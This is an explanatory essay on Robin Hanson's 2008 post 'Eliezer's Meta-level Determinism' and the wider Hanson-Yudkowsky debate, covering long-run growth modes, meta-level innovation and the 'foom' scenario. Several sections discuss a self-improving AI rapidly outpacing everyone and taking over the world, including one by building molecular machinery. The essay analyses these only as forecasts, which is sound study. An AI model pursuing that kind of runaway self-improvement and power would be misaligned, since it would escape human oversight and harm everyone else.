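# Robin Hanson's "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism" (2008): do changes in how innovation works explain past jumps in growth?

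## The two accounts of growth in June 2008

The economist Robin Hanson posted "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism" on the blog Overcoming Bias on 23 June 2008, in reply to an essay that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had posted there the same day. The post is about growth over very long periods. Life on Earth, and later the human economy, seem to have grown at slow and fairly steady rates for most of their history, with a few abrupt jumps to much faster rates. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be claiming that the size of a jump depends mainly on how deeply an innovation changes the process that produces innovations. He called this view meta-level determinism and doubted that history supports it.

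Both men cared about past growth because they wanted to know what would happen once machines became as intelligent as people. Yudkowsky took seriously a scenario nicknamed "foom," in which a single AI rises very fast from modest to overwhelming ability through recursive self-improvement, improving its own design, including its ability to make further improvements. In November 2008 Hanson put the chance of such a sudden rise below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints that estimate along with the June posts.

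Hanson was then an associate professor at George Mason University. He had trained as a physicist and worked in the aerospace industry before taking a doctorate in social science, and he had helped pioneer "idea futures", markets in which people bet on whether a claim will turn out true. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His Cato Unbound contributor page lists *Creating Friendly AI*, his 2001 work on designing machines with benevolent goals, and two chapters in the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Hanson said that he relied on abstractions from people who study economic growth, while Yudkowsky had mostly built his own.

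The exchange developed over nine days. On 15 June Hanson posted "In Innovation, Meta is Max", which argued that the most important innovations are "meta" ones, those that bring faster rates of innovation. He restated this thesis on 19 June in "History of Transition Inequality". There he also compared how much the first group to enter each faster way of growing had gained over everyone else, and found that the advantage shrank each time. A probably tiny lineage of multicellular organisms came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. Invading farmers supplied only about 20 to 50% of the later population in the places he looked at. Western Europeans, who began the Industrial Revolution, increased their relative number of descendants by less than a factor of 2.5.

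A day later, in *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson used this history to make a forecast. An outside view predicts from the record of similar past cases, while an inside view reasons through the details of the case at hand. Hanson held that people trust inside views too much because they forget how quickly errors accumulate over a chain of details. From the record, he expected the next "singularity", by which he meant any abrupt break with earlier growth trends, to bring moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

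Yudkowsky first went after the method. In *The Outside View’s Domain*, on 21 June, he staged a dialogue in which Plato argues that death must lead back to life as sleep leads back to waking. When his companion objects that these are different things, Plato cites the research in favour of outside views. The next day, in "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes", Yudkowsky argued that a likeness in one respect guarantees no likeness in another. A computer chip adds because its makers understood addition, whether or not it resembles an abacus. On 23 June he at last described what he thought the deep causes of growth were, in "Optimization and the Singularity", the essay that Hanson answered. (The 2013 book has "Intelligence Explosion" in place of "Singularity".)

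### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's figures come from *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. He observes that most innovation consists of small gains, which come mainly from people who build and use things. Improving one part of a large system usually improves the whole only a little, so a system with many parts should improve smoothly, and the world economy most smoothly of all. Growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas, but a larger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds growth up. When these two effects roughly balance, output doubles at a fixed interval. Hanson calls a long period of such steady doubling a growth mode, and a switch to a much faster mode is a transition.

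Over roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, the population grew from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, or about one every quarter of a million years. Farmers then doubled their numbers about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. Industrial output doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as the farming population did.

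| Growth mode | What doubles | Began (years ago) | Doubling time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brains | 600 million | 34 million years | 16 |
| Hunting | Population | 2 million | 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | Population, output | 10,000 | 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | World output | 200 | 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson called the row for animal brains very speculative, and it measures brain size rather than an economy. Its doubling time comes from his 1998 paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, revised in 2000. The fossil record suggests that the mass of the largest animals doubled every 70 million years or so, and that the ratio of brain size to body mass raised to the power 2/3 doubled every 50 million. Together these imply a growth rate of 1/50 plus two thirds of 1/70 doublings per million years, so the largest brains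 doubled in size about every 34 million years.

If the next transition resembles the last two, growth should speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and Hanson concluded that the economy would then double every week to every month. This does not quite follow, because a doubling time of fifteen years becomes three months when divided by 60 and three weeks when divided by 250. The forecast fits better with the earlier paper, where Hanson estimated that the industrial mode has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years. He had modelled the Industrial Revolution as a slow changeover, still incomplete in 2000, so the growth people observed was a blend of the old and new modes. Starting from 6.3 years, the paper arrives at next doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which past speedup one copies. The gap between three months and 1.3 weeks comes from the choice of curve, not from any difference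 in the historical record.

Hanson estimated the date of the transition by counting doublings. Hunting lasted for nine doublings and farming for seven, so the transition seemed overdue, since industry had already gone through ten. If industry instead lasts for sixteen, as brain growth did, the transition should come by about 2075.

In the paper, Hanson compared separate growth modes with one long acceleration by fitting both to 54 estimates of world product over two million years. A single accelerating curve, a hyperbola, missed the data by 10% on average, while three exponential modes with adjustable transitions missed by 1.7%. That is a real difference, though the three modes also had more adjustable numbers to help them fit. The early data are also thin. For the whole hunting era before 10,000 BC, Hanson had only a couple of population estimates, from geneticists who reported that they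 could not rule out steady exponential growth. Accordingly, he wrote in the article that the quarter-million-year figure holds if growth in that era was fairly steady. The data also contain only two transitions between human economies.

Hanson did not identify what had caused those transitions, but he wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the key innovations were far more potent than fire, writing, computers or plastics. He guessed that the next transition might come from machines that could replace human labour. Since about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, such machines would affect nearly everything at once. He thought the most likely route was whole brain emulation, a computer model copied from the scanned brain of a particular person.

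### Yudkowsky's optimizers

Yudkowsky's essay is about optimization processes and contains almost no growth rates. He begins with the example of a car, whose parts would almost never form a vehicle of any kind if shuffled at random. A working car is therefore extremely improbable, and something must explain why it exists. He calls that something an optimization process, meaning anything that reliably finds rare, good designs in a large space of possibilities. Two examples are natural selection, which finds efficient replicators, and human thought, which finds things that people want. Yudkowsky grants that the description is approximate, since neither evolution nor a human being pursues a perfectly consistent goal.

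Yudkowsky then separates two levels. The object level consists of the things an optimization process produces or improves, such as a cat or a plough. The meta level is the structure of the process itself, which for natural selection is little more than a cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. The cat is vastly more complicated than the cycle that made it. He finds this unsurprising, because natural selection began by accident, whereas the cat is the result of billions of years of selection.

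Animal brains also optimize, but for most of history they did so weakly. What a cat learns is lost when the cat dies, and a beaver builds dams but could never work out how to build a beehive. Humans, by contrast, invent artifacts of every kind and pass their skills on through language and writing. They also work much faster than natural selection, which needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

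Yudkowsky's argument depends on feedback. Genes do not usually redesign natural selection, but he lists a few exceptions: cells bundled genes together, DNA separated the storage of information from the machinery that uses it, and sex recombined groups of genes at random. He thinks any competent programmer would come up with such ideas in the first ten minutes, yet biologists organise the whole history of life around them. He infers that changes at the meta level are powerful and rare.

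Yudkowsky sees human history in much the same way. Writing and science changed how people think, and he counts them as the human counterparts of cells and sex. But they did not change the brain. A modern scientist has the same prefrontal cortex as the first farmers, and the first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs from evidence, could not rewire his own brain to follow it. Yudkowsky calls such an unchanged part of an optimizer a protected level. Progress can still accelerate, because each discovery opens the way to others. He compares this to a search that jumps from island to island, where good islands tend to be near better ones but the jumper's legs never get stronger.

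This is why Yudkowsky thinks Hanson drew the wrong graph. Hanson plots output against time. Yudkowsky would plot the optimization power that goes into a process against the optimized product that comes out. A fixed optimizer supplies power at a constant rate, so time is a fair stand-in for power and the two graphs look alike. They start to differ once the product changes the optimizer.

In this exchange, a full AGI is an artificial general intelligence that can redesign itself completely, down to its machine code. At least the laws of physics would stay fixed, but nothing fixed would do any of the optimizing. The output of the process would become its input, which Yudkowsky describes as folding the graph in on itself. In a comment that November, he explained the phrase with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, the distance covered is x = ct, a straight line. If the speed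 instead grows in proportion to the distance already covered, then dx/dt = kx, and the line becomes an exponential curve.

One can take the example a step further than Yudkowsky did. He says that products already accelerate under a fixed optimizer. If that growth is exponential, it follows dP/dt = rP, where the optimizer sets r. If the products also improve the optimizer, so that r rises in proportion to P, the equation becomes dP/dt = kP², whose solution reaches infinity at a finite date. A physical system would hit some limit first, but the calculation helps explain why Yudkowsky expected the folded curve to have a new shape, while Hanson expected another exponential with a shorter doubling time.

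The argument depends on how much ability an AI gains by improving itself. Yudkowsky allows for a threshold below which an AI is too weak to improve itself, just as a chimpanzee could not rewrite its own brain. He also considers the objection that each equal gain in ability might require exponentially more rewriting than the last. If so, feedback would achieve very little, because even a system that put all its ability into self-improvement would gain ability only about as fast as the logarithm of time. He replies that natural selection acted on the hominid line with roughly constant force, and the steps towards human intelligence do not seem to have taken exponentially longer each time. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a single lineage and a very different kind of optimizer, and it assumes that equal steps in intelligence can be defined.

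In the next paragraph, Yudkowsky calls all of this "mere analogic reasoning" and says that such analogies are good for qualitative predictions at best. He objects to forecasting one-month doublings for every possible next innovation. Suppose a series of drugs comes onto the market, each adding five IQ points. The drugs touch the protected level only slightly, so the old graphs should still hold, and he could believe that the economic doubling time would fall to something like seven years. But if the innovation is a self-improving AI that thinks millions of times faster than people and can build things molecule by molecule, he sees no reason why the doubling time should be as long as a month.

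### Two meanings of "meta"

Hanson and Yudkowsky both say that meta-level innovations matter most, but they mean different things by "meta." Hanson calls an innovation meta if it changes how fast other innovations accumulate, while Yudkowsky calls it meta if it changes the structure of the optimizer.

Hanson's definition makes "meta is max" almost a tautology, because a change in the growth rate eventually outweighs any single change in the level of output. If an invention instantly multiplied a farming economy's output tenfold but left its doubling time at 900 years, a neighbour without the invention but with a doubling time of 15 years would catch up in about half a century and then keep pulling further ahead. Whether such changes in growth rate have occurred, and how often, is an empirical question. Hanson counted about four, and he could find no trace of any other single technology in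 the growth of the world economy as a whole.

Yudkowsky's definition doesn't mention growth, so whether meta-level changes speed up growth is an empirical question. One can establish that sex altered the cycle of natural selection without knowing whether growth sped up afterwards. Hanson uses "meta" very differently. Yudkowsky puts writing among the inventions that structure human history, while Hanson names it as one of the textbook innovations that fall far short of causing a transition. Hanson counts farming as meta because growth sped up some 250-fold, yet the discovery that seeds can be sown seems to be an object-level trick that left the human brain as it was.

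The two men were also measuring different things. Hanson looked at population and resource use. Yudkowsky was interested in the speed at which a process finds improvements, which need not change at the same rate as population or harvests. He later called this speed optimization velocity, but in June he wrote instead that when a change reaches the meta level, as sex or science did, history enters a new epoch "and everything proceeds faster from there". Taken as a claim about growth, this can be checked against the dates of the known speedups, and Hanson did so the same day.

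## Hanson's argument that history does not fit the ranking

Hanson wrote *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* in a hurry because he too was about to travel. Before he turns to history, he makes four points about what he and Yudkowsky disagreed on.

Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson would predict one-month doublings whether the next big invention was a self-improving AI or a pill. Hanson answers that his forecast is unconditional and does not assume that every innovation would bring the same growth rate. Because he is unsure which innovation comes next and what rate each would bring, he bases the forecast on the size of past speedups. This answers the charge of inconsistency but makes the precision of his forecast harder to defend. Suppose someone gave even odds to drugs that cut the doubling time to seven years and an AI that cuts it to a day. Neither outcome falls within Hanson's range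 of a week to a month. The range is reasonable only if the next transition will be similar in size to earlier ones regardless of its cause, an assumption Yudkowsky doubted.

Hanson also thinks that the two forecasts may not conflict yet. His forecast concerns the next big innovation, while Yudkowsky's much larger estimate concerns full AGI, and neither had said that full AGI comes next. If whole brain emulation arrived first, the economy could speed up 60- to 250-fold, and a self-improving AI could still cause a far more drastic change later.

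Yudkowsky had contrasted his own "deep causes" with Hanson's "surface analogies". Hanson replies that he relies on what social scientists have long understood about innovation, while Yudkowsky relies on a new and untested theory, so anyone not yet persuaded by that theory could reasonably use Hanson's analysis in the meantime. This is fair for the general economics, but the division of history into exponential growth modes was much newer. In the paper that set it out, Hanson wrote that to his knowledge nobody had formally modelled long-term growth in this way.

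His last preliminary point is that Yudkowsky had said nothing about inequality. This matters because foom is the claim that one AI will pull far ahead of everybody else, and an economy that doubles every week could still consist of many rivals growing side by side. In *Outside View of Singularity* Hanson had given three reasons why the first movers' advantage has shrunk. Fewer generations now pass per doubling, so a lineage with an early lead has less time to outbreed the rest. People copy each other's ideas, whereas a species with a useful gene mostly spreads by displacing its competitors. And regions have come to depend on each other, so Britain, which started the Industrial Revolution, gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. A reader raised a good objection under that post, one that does not depend on a theory of meta levels. Farming and industrial methods were easy to copy,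 the reader argued, while the owner of an AI can keep its code on a private server.

### The ranking

Hanson condenses several passages from Yudkowsky's essay into a ranking. He reads Yudkowsky as claiming that growth rates depend mostly on innovations at three levels, with the most important at the top.

| Level | Kind of innovation | Examples | Expected speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new dominant optimization process | Natural selection, human brains with culture, full AGI | By far the largest |
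| 2 | An improvement to such a process | Cells, sex, writing, science | Much smaller |
| 3 | A key object-level innovation that opens the way to others | None given | Smaller still |

Yudkowsky had not written down any such ranking. His essay lends some support to the order of the top two rows, because he says that writing and science do not rival the brain in complexity and have only a shallow effect on it. But this claim is about complexity, and it was Hanson who extended it to growth. Hanson also complains that Yudkowsky gives no theoretical argument for the ranking. Yudkowsky indeed gives none for the order, although he does argue in the essay that feedback into an optimizer is powerful.

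Hanson uses the ranking to derive predictions that dates and growth rates could contradict. The largest speedups should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture. The next largest should coincide with cells and sex in biology, and with writing and science in human history.

### Five events in the fossil record

For biology, Hanson uses a list of the five main dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago); filamentous prokaryotes, simple cells without a nucleus that grow in threads (3.5 billion); single-celled eukaryotes, which have a nucleus (1.8 billion); sexual eukaryotes (1.1 billion); and metazoans, or many-celled animals (0.6 billion). He says that perhaps two of the five are improvements to an optimizer, by which he presumably means cells and sex, and that none is the arrival of a new optimizer. He finds the beginning of human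 culture far less noticeable than these events. He concludes only that the data do not strongly support the ranking, and he adds that the fossil record is too poor for anyone to expect a close match.

The list probably could not have included the start of natural selection. Yudkowsky counts cells among the things that natural selection produced, so selection must have begun before there were any cells to leave fossils. There was also no earlier growth rate to compare it with. Life had no capability before anything replicated, so calculating how much natural selection sped up its growth would mean dividing by zero. Because the list starts with the first cells, its omission of this event is not evidence against the ranking.

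Human culture differs because it did leave remains. But on Hanson's dates humans go back only two million years, about 0.05% of the time since the first cells, so a list of events hundreds of millions of years apart is poorly suited to detecting them. In the comments on the post, readers disputed his judgment. One pointed out that the large mammals of North America disappeared at roughly the time people arrived, and another that no pottery predates human culture.

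The list also gives only dates, and the date when a kind of organism appeared does not show how fast anything was growing. The palaeobiologist J. William Schopf, whose work the list draws on, studied rates of evolutionary change, not growth. In *Disparate Rates, Differing Fates* (1995), he compared ancient microfossils with living cyanobacteria, a group of photosynthetic bacteria. Of 143 threadlike fossil forms, 37% were essentially indistinguishable in shape from living species, as were 25% of 120 round ones. Some lineages had hardly changed in a billion years or more. Such stasis is rare among the plants and animals of the last 550 million years.

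Evolution was slow while asexual microbes dominated and much faster among sexual plants and animals, which seems to favour Yudkowsky. But Schopf did not think the lack of sex could be the only reason for the slow pace. He gave more weight to the hardiness of cyanobacteria, which can live in almost any environment and so had little need to change. He also warned that the early record is very incomplete, and that a microbe can keep its shape while its internal chemistry evolves.

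It is also uncertain when sex began. Hanson put a question mark after "Sexual" in his list. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), which uses much the same events, dates sex to about 1.2 billion years ago and mentions evidence of eukaryotes from as early as 2.5 billion years ago. According to *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (2016), the last common ancestor of all eukaryotes may already have been sexual, and the pace of evolution did not pick up directly after eukaryotic cells appeared. If so, roughly a billion years may have passed between the first sexual organisms and the first animals, which is a long time if sex was supposed to speed up everything that followed.

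When readers of the blog LessWrong later reread the old posts, a commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer’s Meta-level Determinism* argued that the deeper a change lies, the longer it takes to show up at the object level. Suppose an invention raises the growth rate by a fixed amount *a*. After a time *t*, it has added *at* to the logarithm of total capability. If it instead makes the growth rate climb steadily, by *b* per unit of time, it has added *bt*²/2, which is smaller than *at* when *t* is small, however large it becomes later. This is a reasonable defence, but if a speedup may follow its cause after any length of time, hardly any list of dates could refute the ranking.

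Hanson later wrote in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that the revolutionary changes in the history of life came at roughly equal intervals, so there is no obvious sign that one made the next come sooner.

### The last three transitions

Hanson puts more trust in the recent transitions, to humans, farming and industry. The ranking implies that the transition to humans was by far the strongest of these, because it introduced a new optimizer, but the three changes in growth rate seem to him similar in size.

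Hanson gives no figures in the post, but one can reconstruct the comparison from IEEE Spectrum. Brain size doubled sixteen times in about 600 million years, or about once every 37 million years, while the hunting population doubled every 250,000 years. The human transition was therefore a speedup of about 150-fold. The figures for farming and industry are Hanson's own. The last column of the table repeats the comparison with the model he preferred in his earlier paper, in which industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years.

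| Transition to | What doubles before and after | Speedup, 2008 article | Speedup, earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Brain size, then population | 150 | 152 |
| Farming | Population, then population | 250 | 246 |
| Industry | Output, then output | 60 | 144 |

Farming ranks first with either set of numbers, and the human transition does not stand out. The argument is weakest in its doubling time for hunters, because a longer time makes the human speedup smaller and the farming speedup larger. If hunters had doubled their numbers every 50,000 years, the human transition would be a 750-fold speedup and farming only a 56-fold one, the pattern Hanson says Yudkowsky should expect. But nine doublings at that pace take less than half a million years, so the population would have had to stay nearly flat for the first million and a half years.

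One estimate is evidence against this. Hanson used a figure of about half a million people at 750,000 BC. With 10,000 people at two million BC and 4 million at 10,000 BC, the population doubled about every 220,000 years before 750,000 BC and about every 250,000 years after it, so growth looks steady. But the half-million figure was for some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC, and Hanson took the midpoint.

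The other difficulty is that brain size and population are different things, as Hanson conceded in the paper. He included brain growth because an economy of human-like creatures seems to have had to wait for a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. Other biological measures would have given similar results, with a 280-fold speedup from the mass of the largest animals and a 200-fold speedup from brain size relative to body size. But to compare population with population, he would have needed a growth rate for the number of animals before humans, and if that number was roughly constant, the speedup has no upper limit. The similarity of the three speedups is evidence against the ranking only for someone who already accepts brain size as the forerunner of population.

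### What caused farming and industry

The other two transitions do not have this problem, since Hanson could track population or output throughout. Their speedups do not in themselves count against the ranking either, because it places writing and science on the same level. Hanson objected here that scholars had long disputed what caused each transition, yet Yudkowsky seemed to have chosen one cause for each: culture passed down the generations for the first humans, writing for farming, and scientific thinking for industry.

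Hanson says he does not know enough about the first humans to comment. In *History of Transition Inequality*, he had referred to the key innovation in the human brain and added "whatever that was".

He does feel able to judge farming. Writing appeared at roughly the same time, but he finds it much more plausible that farming led to writing than the reverse. Few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help anyone farm. He thinks people slowly accumulated skills in managing plants and animals until they knew enough to live off the plants near one place instead of wandering to new ones.

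Hanson guesses that the key to industry was networks of science-like specialists, which could not form until the economy had reached a certain scale and density. He does not think industry came from a scientific way of thinking, which had appeared in many times and places without being especially useful by itself.

Hanson made an early version of this guess in his paper on growth modes. He reasoned that a new mode should exist on a small scale inside the old economy before it takes over, already growing at its own faster rate. He therefore looked for something that was doubling every 6 to 15 years well before the whole economy did. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years, and the number of important discoveries every 20. He thought this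 pointed, "though only weakly", to networks of specialists who spread knowledge by subject, whereas seeds and tools had earlier spread from place to place. He was right to be cautious, because the number of journals would also have grown if scientific thinking had been the cause.

In the paper, Hanson asked why an economy capable of faster growth had not grown that fast before. He thought the simplest answer was that a new growth mode is impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy makes more attempts and so has more chances to stumble on a new mode. Under either explanation, ordinary growth can bring on a transition without any earlier change in how people think.

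Farming is a stronger counterexample to Yudkowsky's view than industry is. Farming is an object-level skill, and on Hanson's figures it brought the largest of the three speedups. Hanson explains industry by a network of specialists who write for one another, which changes how people search for ideas without changing their brains. That is very close to what Yudkowsky means by a meta-level improvement, so for industry Hanson may only have replaced one such improvement with another.

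### Ability and wisdom

Hanson accepts that innovations can be sorted by Yudkowsky's scheme and that the more meta ones are probably stronger, all else equal, but he thinks the correlation is much weaker than Yudkowsky expects. He concludes that full AGI might not be among the most dramatic transitions if it supplied only the ability to change its own meta level. A machine with that full ability need not have "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes".

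Someone who can edit every line of a program but has no idea how it works will mostly break it. Yudkowsky would have agreed, since the AI in his scenario understands its own design completely. Hanson's point applies to the time before such understanding exists. He thought most innovation proceeds through many small discoveries. If machines gain access to their own code early but learn to use it well only in this way, then first gaining access may make little difference to growth.

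## Yudkowsky's replies and the 2013 book

Yudkowsky answered in a comment under the post. He wrote that he felt "a bit overinterpreted" and that farming had not crossed his mind when he was thinking of major innovations. He then worked out in five steps how farming would look from his point of view. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint the comment.

In Yudkowsky's account, natural selection first gave humans language, a grasp of cause and effect, and the ability to plan far ahead. People then realised that seeds sown now would feed them six months later, and told their friends and children. He sees no direct significance for optimization in that discovery. Some regions then went from well-fed hunter-gatherers to a hundred times as many badly fed farmers. Each farmer may have thought slightly worse than a hunter, but far more people were thinking, so farming "may have hit back to the meta level" after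 all. Farmers later grew more than they ate, tax collectors stole the surplus, and governments, cities and specialised professions followed. Finally, people in the cities invented writing.

This account puts writing after farming, as Hanson did. It also weakens the distinction between levels, because if growing more food reaches the meta level by feeding more thinkers, so does almost any invention that lets more people live.

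Hanson replied by quoting Yudkowsky's sentence about changes like sex and science, after which "everything proceeds faster from there". He asked whether Yudkowsky hadn't meant that such changes would tend to cause the speedups people observe. If past speedups had other causes, Hanson asked, "why worry that a future meta-level change will cause a speedup then?" Yudkowsky could either keep the link between meta-level changes and past speedups, even though farming counted against it, or drop the link and find another reason to expect a speedup from a machine that redesigns itself.

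Yudkowsky still gave farming little weight when the debate resumed in November. Hanson had described an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another so fast that it might take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that such a company would have to do something on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, then said this was the wrong list because farming "sets too low a standard". By Hanson's figures, farming brought the largest speedup, so Yudkowsky must have been ranking innovations by something other than their effect on growth.

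### Better wolves, fewer wolves

Yudkowsky wrote in "Observing Optimization" on 21 November that it had not occurred to him to derive predictions about growth rates from his essay. He thought Hanson was right to try, but he considered growth in numbers a poor measure of optimization velocity, the speed at which a process finds improvements.

Suppose a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy a day. Natural selection replaces the old kind with the new, but if the supply of prey is fixed, the land that fed 100 old wolves now feeds only about 91 new ones. Yudkowsky thought much human invention might be similar, since better weapons don't raise the number of people the land can support. He also recalled hearing that either Warren Buffett or Charlie Munger disliked cost-cutting technology in highly competitive industries, because customers get the whole gain.

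The wolf is a good example, but the investor's complaint barely weakens Hanson's argument. The complaint is about who gets the benefit. Hanson's measure for the industrial era was the output of the world economy, and a cheaper product still adds to that.

Yudkowsky would instead measure natural selection by how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after selection pressures shift. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives the standard formulas. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. If it does, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. With a 3% advantage and 100,000 animals, the chance is 6% and the time is 768 generations. Neither figure depends on whether the population grows afterwards.

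He expected sex to make such replacements more numerous and faster, and to raise the limit on how much genetic information a species can maintain against harmful mutations. He did not know whether it should produce more species or fewer, because it also holds a population together by mixing its genes. Biologists had similar trouble judging evolutionary progress in general. In 1966 George Williams questioned the idea that organisms grow more complex over time, pointing out that the "simple" liver fluke goes through more life stages than a frog. Yudkowsky also recalled a dispute over the Cambrian explosion, when the main animal groups first diverged. Some saw a burst of creativity, while others replied that the differences were small at the time and look large only because of what the groups later became.

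Yudkowsky did not regard Hanson's growth modes as a rival theory, because they record when growth changed without explaining why. He said he might have to discard his own model if Hanson had a simpler causal model that fitted the data well.

Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to history, he hoped there were other data to connect them to, because otherwise he did not see how anyone could be confident in them. Yudkowsky answered that the amount of data needed depends on what a theory is used for. Forecasting a doubling time requires a close fit to data, he argued, but much less is needed to predict that there should be no rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian, or to ask whether optimization curves happen to fall in the narrow range that would allow a smooth rise of AI. But the rabbit prediction is easy only because a mass of evidence already supports the order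 in which animals evolved. Nobody had comparable evidence about optimization curves, and Hanson disputed, among other things, whether the range is narrow.

### Slope, resources and efficiency

Later the same day, Yudkowsky split optimization velocity into three parts in *Life's Story Continues*. The slope is the number and quality of improvements close to the current design, and how easily the search can reach them. Resources are what the search has to work with, such as the number of animals in a population. Efficiency is how much searching a process gets out of given resources, which depends on the optimizer's structure.

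Yudkowsky guessed that in some populations, the speed of natural selection rises with the logarithm of population size until the search has covered all the nearby genetic possibilities. He had not done the mathematics, but he thought the guess could be tested in a laboratory. By this rule, growth from Hanson's 4 million hunters to a hundred times as many farmers would speed up natural selection by only about 30%. The guess concerns genes, and he offered no such rule for ideas.

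In 2013 Yudkowsky was "shocked" to learn of molecular evidence that human genes may have changed up to a hundred times faster since farming began. He wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that much of this change may have involved digesting milk and wheat or adapting skin colour to latitude. If the finding is right, farming greatly accelerated natural selection, even by Yudkowsky's own kind of measure, without altering the cycle of mutation, recombination and selection.

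He then went through the events on Hanson's list, adding DNA.

| Event | What it changed, in Yudkowsky's view | Meta-level? |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Genes share one fate and keep what they produce, so specialisation pays | "A matter of taste" |
| DNA | Storing information becomes separate from chemical work, and copying more accurate | Perhaps |
| Threadlike microbes, cells with a nucleus | "Meh, so what" | No |
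| Sex | Recombination joins the cycle of mutation and selection | Yes, the model case |
| Many-celled animals | Cells with the same genes take on different jobs | No, but a huge new range of designs |

While discussing DNA, Yudkowsky remarked that his abstractions were "already breaking down". He suggested that anything that changes the slope drastically enough should perhaps count as meta-level too. That would make the theory harder to test, because one could reclassify as meta-level any object-level innovation that turned out to matter greatly.

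A reader objected to "Meh, so what". Mitochondria gave cells with a nucleus enough energy to run much larger genomes, and the reader argued that this sped up evolution and widened the range of designs it could reach. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky knew what cell walls were really for, since they also speed up reactions by keeping chemicals close together.

Yudkowsky argued that meta-level changes are rare because evolution cannot plan. A change that would speed up evolution a thousand generations from now dies out unless it also helps its carriers within the next two or so. The fossil record should therefore consist mostly of object-level innovations that made others possible, even if meta-level ones are powerful. One reader replied that long-term and short-term benefits often coincide, since offspring that evolve faster can keep ahead of their parents' parasites. Another mentioned the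 very high mutation rate in the genes for cone snail venom. If natural selection tunes mutation rates gene by gene, there may be many small meta-level changes that nobody has counted.

Yudkowsky denied that his view was as simple as "meta-level determinism". He wrote that brains improved a great deal between the first sexual animals and the first humans, though little changed at the meta level, and that some object-level innovations are enormous. His thesis was that all this happened without recursion (an optimizer improving itself), and that adding recursion should change the picture drastically.

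Hanson partly agreed. He wrote that meta innovations may be bigger than others on average, but that an innovation's "oomph" depends on a lot more than being meta, including how much new search space it opens. He had already granted in June that meta innovations are probably stronger when all else is equal, so the two were now close on the history of life, though they still disagreed about recursion.

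### Flat or foom

Yudkowsky had stated his claim about recursion most compactly eleven days earlier, in a comment under Hanson's post "AI Go Foom". He wrote that if you take any reasonable set of curves that fits the history of optimization so far, and apply them to an AI that puts much of its output into improving its own efficiency, the result is flat below a certain threshold and foom above it.

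He later compared this to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Suppose each improvement leads on average to *k* more. If *k* is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *k*) improvements: two when *k* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9, a hundred when it is 0.99. If *k* stays above 1, the chain can grow without limit. An AI with *k* just below 1 could therefore improve a good deal and then stop, so "flat or foom" holds only if few AIs fall in that range and *k* does not drop below 1 as the easy improvements run out.

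*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* presents a softer version of the claim. A self-improving mind either gets stuck without outside help or breaks through into a fast intelligence explosion. Some minds on the border might make slow, steady progress, but Yudkowsky thought the border "need not be wide" and that any mind on it would be moving towards the explosion.

Hanson replied in 2008 that the claim seemed to depend on which innovations count as meta. Economists already study which changes raise growth rates, and he wanted to see how Yudkowsky's distinction compared with theirs.

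### What the November reply costs

Yudkowsky's reply removes the conflict with Hanson's data. If optimization velocity and population can move in opposite directions, three similar jumps in growth are not evidence of three similar jumps in velocity. But by the same reasoning, no jump in growth is evidence that a meta-level change sped anything up. The threshold claim also depends on fitting curves to the history of optimization, which Yudkowsky never did. This leaves the causal argument that an optimizer that improves itself should behave differently from one that does not.

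Yudkowsky's remaining historical evidence was the evolution of human intelligence, which did not seem to take exponentially longer at each step. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* strengthens this argument with formulas for how mutations spread. If each new mutation had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, most would have vanished and the rest would have spread very slowly, yet brains kept growing. Hanson doubted that natural selection had worked at constant efficiency all that time, because it may have built up a library of reusable parts. In that case, improvements could have become harder to find while selection became better at finding them, and progress would still have looked steady.

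Foom is also a claim about power, and the wolf example poses a problem for that claim. Yudkowsky said that knowledge turns into power only "at the tail end of a very long process". If that process could hide the effects of sex for many millions of years, he needs to explain why it would be short for an AI. The explanation he proposed in 2013 was that a sufficiently able AI could work out how proteins fold and use them to build molecular machinery, without waiting for new factories.

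The reader of *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* who expected deeper changes to take longer to show made a related point. Yudkowsky wrote that societies invest too little in meta-level improvements partly because these take time to produce benefits. If we compare *at* with *bt*²/2, the deeper invention catches up after a time of 2*a*/*b*. This delay helps explain why sex might leave no mark at the date it appeared. But it also means that access to its own code need not transform an AI quickly unless *b*, the rate at which growth speeds up, is large, and we have no value for *b* from history.

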